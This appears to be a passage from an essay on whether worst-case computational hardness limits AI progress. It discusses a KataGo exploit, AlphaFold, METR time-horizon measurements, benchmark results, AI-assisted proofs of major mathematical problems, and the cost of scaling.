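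Strong play in the positions that normally arise can also hide serious weaknesses in others that an opponent can contrive. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, which plays Go at a superhuman level. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by luring it into forming large circular groups of stones and then capturing them. A good amateur learned the strategy and beat KataGo too.

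Protein folding is a similar case outside games. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Gwern quotes Naam, whose argument from chemistry appeared earlier, giving some kinds of protein folding as an example of an exponentially hard problem. In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the lowest-energy fold is NP-hard even in a simplified model, where the amino acids sit on a cubic grid and come in only two types.

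In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organisers regard 90 as roughly comparable to experimental accuracy. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on known structures, and it compares each protein with related ones in other species rather than searching for the lowest-energy structure. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, for instance, they probably touch in the folded protein.

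AlphaFold works because natural proteins are a special set of inputs. Evolution favours chains that fold reliably, and it produces families of related proteins that can be compared. AlphaFold is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, and it predicts the final shape without showing how the chain folds into it. Biologists mostly want the shapes of natural proteins, so the difficulty of predicting how arbitrary chains fold has mattered little to them.

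In all three cases, a worst-case proof poorly predicted how well machines would do on the inputs people cared about. But the forum commenter could still have called the programs party tricks, because each did only one kind of task.

### General systems

Language models are a better test because a single model can attempt many kinds of task. The research organisation METR gives models software and research tasks, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

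Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this horizon was 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of METR's hardest tasks. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that the next record was roughly 16 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, and that METR warned that measurements at that level were noisy.

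METR responded by adding longer tasks, and published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

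Horizons are much shorter if the model has to be reliable. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the model had the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, a third of its 50% horizon. So it must have failed at many short tasks for reasons other than their length.

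Scores on two other tests rose very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score from a leading model was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI, but only the lower score allows a fair comparison between developers. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems with checkable answers. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026.

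Models still do badly on some kinds of work. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested models on 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the best model solved two within a fixed budget. This shows that models are far from being able to solve every problem they are given. It doesn't show that they are below human level, because mathematicians have failed for decades to solve many of Erdős's problems.

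METR's new tests include tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a likely reason. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is much easier when a program can check the answer. Such failures limit current systems, but they come from a lack of feedback and not obviously from a combinatorial explosion.

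Success on benchmarks may also overstate what models can do at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark would be about nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long, even though Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. Part of the gap arises because METR times people with general skills, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. The rest probably reflects vague goals and messy surroundings. Naam also finds that the length of tasks models could complete at this success rate inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

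These results refute the claim that nothing scales beyond toy problems, but they don't show how much of the success on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest of human work.

### Mathematical proofs

Mathematics is the clearest case of success on problems that weren't designed as tests. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains the result, which is that the equations for flowing fluids can sometimes "blow up", or predict infinite quantities. Human mathematicians were close to a solution themselves. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), they said they thought the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very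 little from it.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that a simple estimate of the number of primes up to n has an error of only about √n. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof within about a day, using several independent checkers. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic later used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines.

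Claude and Alpöge worked together for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, and that Claude then supplied key steps he doesn't yet fully understand.

Dean and Naibo described the automated successes known in 2024 as brute-force searches for results of low logical complexity. The Riemann Hypothesis also has low logical complexity, because it is equivalent to the claim that every whole number passes a certain computable test. But its proof, even in its shortened form, is far too long for a program to have found by trying every possible text.

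Finding a proof of limited length is an NP-complete problem, so this is a striking success on a very large instance of a hard problem, but it isn't a fast general method. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that whether P equals NP is still open.

### What the progress cost

A defender of the intractability argument can accept all these successes and ask what resources they required. Even if a problem is exponentially hard, engineers can make steady progress for a while by exponentially increasing the resources they use.

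Their spending has certainly grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computation that goes into training leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The best-known evidence about what it buys comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate computation to a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of the computation C:

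loss = a / C^0.05,

where a is a constant. To halve the loss, one has to multiply C by 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million.

Under this formula, enough computation could remove all of the loss. But text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated this minimum separately. Their formula implies an exponent of about 0.154 for the loss above the minimum, so halving that part takes only about 90 times as much computation.

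Under such a law, the computation required grows polynomially or exponentially depending on how one measures accuracy. With the 2020 exponent, reducing the error to ε takes computation proportional to (1/ε)^20, which is polynomial in 1/ε. But if accuracy is measured in correct decimal digits, d digits require an error of 10^−d, and the computation grows as 10^(20d), which is exponential in d. Each further digit multiplies the computation by 10^20, or by about three million with the newer exponent.

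For some tasks, engineers can reduce errors without a larger training run by having a model repeat each short step and choosing the answer by vote, as in the million-move Tower of Hanoi experiment.

Time horizons also show that loss is a poor measure of ability. A 40-hour week is 600 times GPT-4's four minutes, so a model that makes errors at random would need an error rate per step about 600 times lower to reach it. If that rate fell in proportion to the reducible loss, the newer exponent would require about 10^18 times as much computation. Computation that grows fivefold a year increases less than 300-fold in three and a half years. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from changes such as reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and better use of tools.

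A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. The effective computing available for AI also grows about tenfold a year, according to the estimate by Genewein and colleagues described earlier, so the horizon has grown roughly in proportion to it. If each extra hour of work had doubled the computing needed, a tenfold increase in computing would have added only about three hours to the horizon each year. However, a week's work may consist of many manageable steps, so this rough comparison provides little evidence about problems where the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially.

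Here too, the same progress can look like diminishing returns or exponential growth, depending on the unit. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and Naam reports that a five-point gain on it has corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. A 15-point gain looks steady on the index but corresponds to a horizon eight times as long.

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen very fast. Stanford's 2025 *AI Index* reports that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a standard test of knowledge fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens in under two years. But the last few points on a test can be very expensive for the most advanced models. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI test, and needed 172 times as much computation to reach 87.5%, at thousands of dollars per puzzle. Little more than a year later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% for 52 cents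 per puzzle. The high cost in 2024 was due much more to the methods of the time than to the difficulty of the puzzles.

AI is less impressive on research problems that people have already worked on extensively. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, and each further 1% now cost about $2,500 in human labour. METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 to improve on the current record. The two best models improved it by about 1% and 1.5%, and none was cheaper than people for budgets above about $3,300. The estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

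If each improvement were exponentially harder than the last, progress should slow unless spending accelerates. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for two and a half months and concluded, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing wasn't the cause, and estimated that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

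METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this judgment. Outsiders can't check it because, as Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report. The measurements also cover mainly tasks that are easy to verify. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Progress on easily verified tasks shows no sign of slowing yet, but the reason it hasn't slowed is disputed.

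### What could settle the question

Van Rooij and colleagues respond to such evidence by arguing that success on benchmarks doesn't measure human-likeness. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, and a system can answer them correctly without behaving as a person would in other situations. KataGo, for example, overlooked a danger that competent amateurs can see.

This reply defends a claim about human-like minds, but it doesn't support a limit on what AI can achieve, because a machine can prove theorems or predict protein shapes without resembling a person. Benchmarks are therefore relevant to whether AI can match human abilities, even if they are weak evidence about whether it works like a human mind.

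Both questions call for measuring how data and computation requirements grow. To test human-likeness, researchers could record how people respond to new situations of increasing length and decide in advance which responses count as human. They could then measure how much data and computation a learner needs to beat chance by a fixed margin at each length. If each extra sentence multiplied the requirement by the same factor, that would support van Rooij and colleagues, whereas growth as a modest power of the length would count against them.

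Researchers could test how ability scales by keeping the model and method fixed, increasing the size of a task and recording how much computation is needed to reach a given success rate. Three or four sizes, each double the last, would be enough to distinguish polynomial from exponential growth, as long as the larger tasks were harder and not just longer.

AI companies have the best data for such a test on real work. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often their models succeed on tasks of different lengths. In November, OpenAI published how its models' ability to predict text has improved over time. If both companies also published what they spent at each task length, outsiders could see whether costs rise steadily or explosively as projects get longer.
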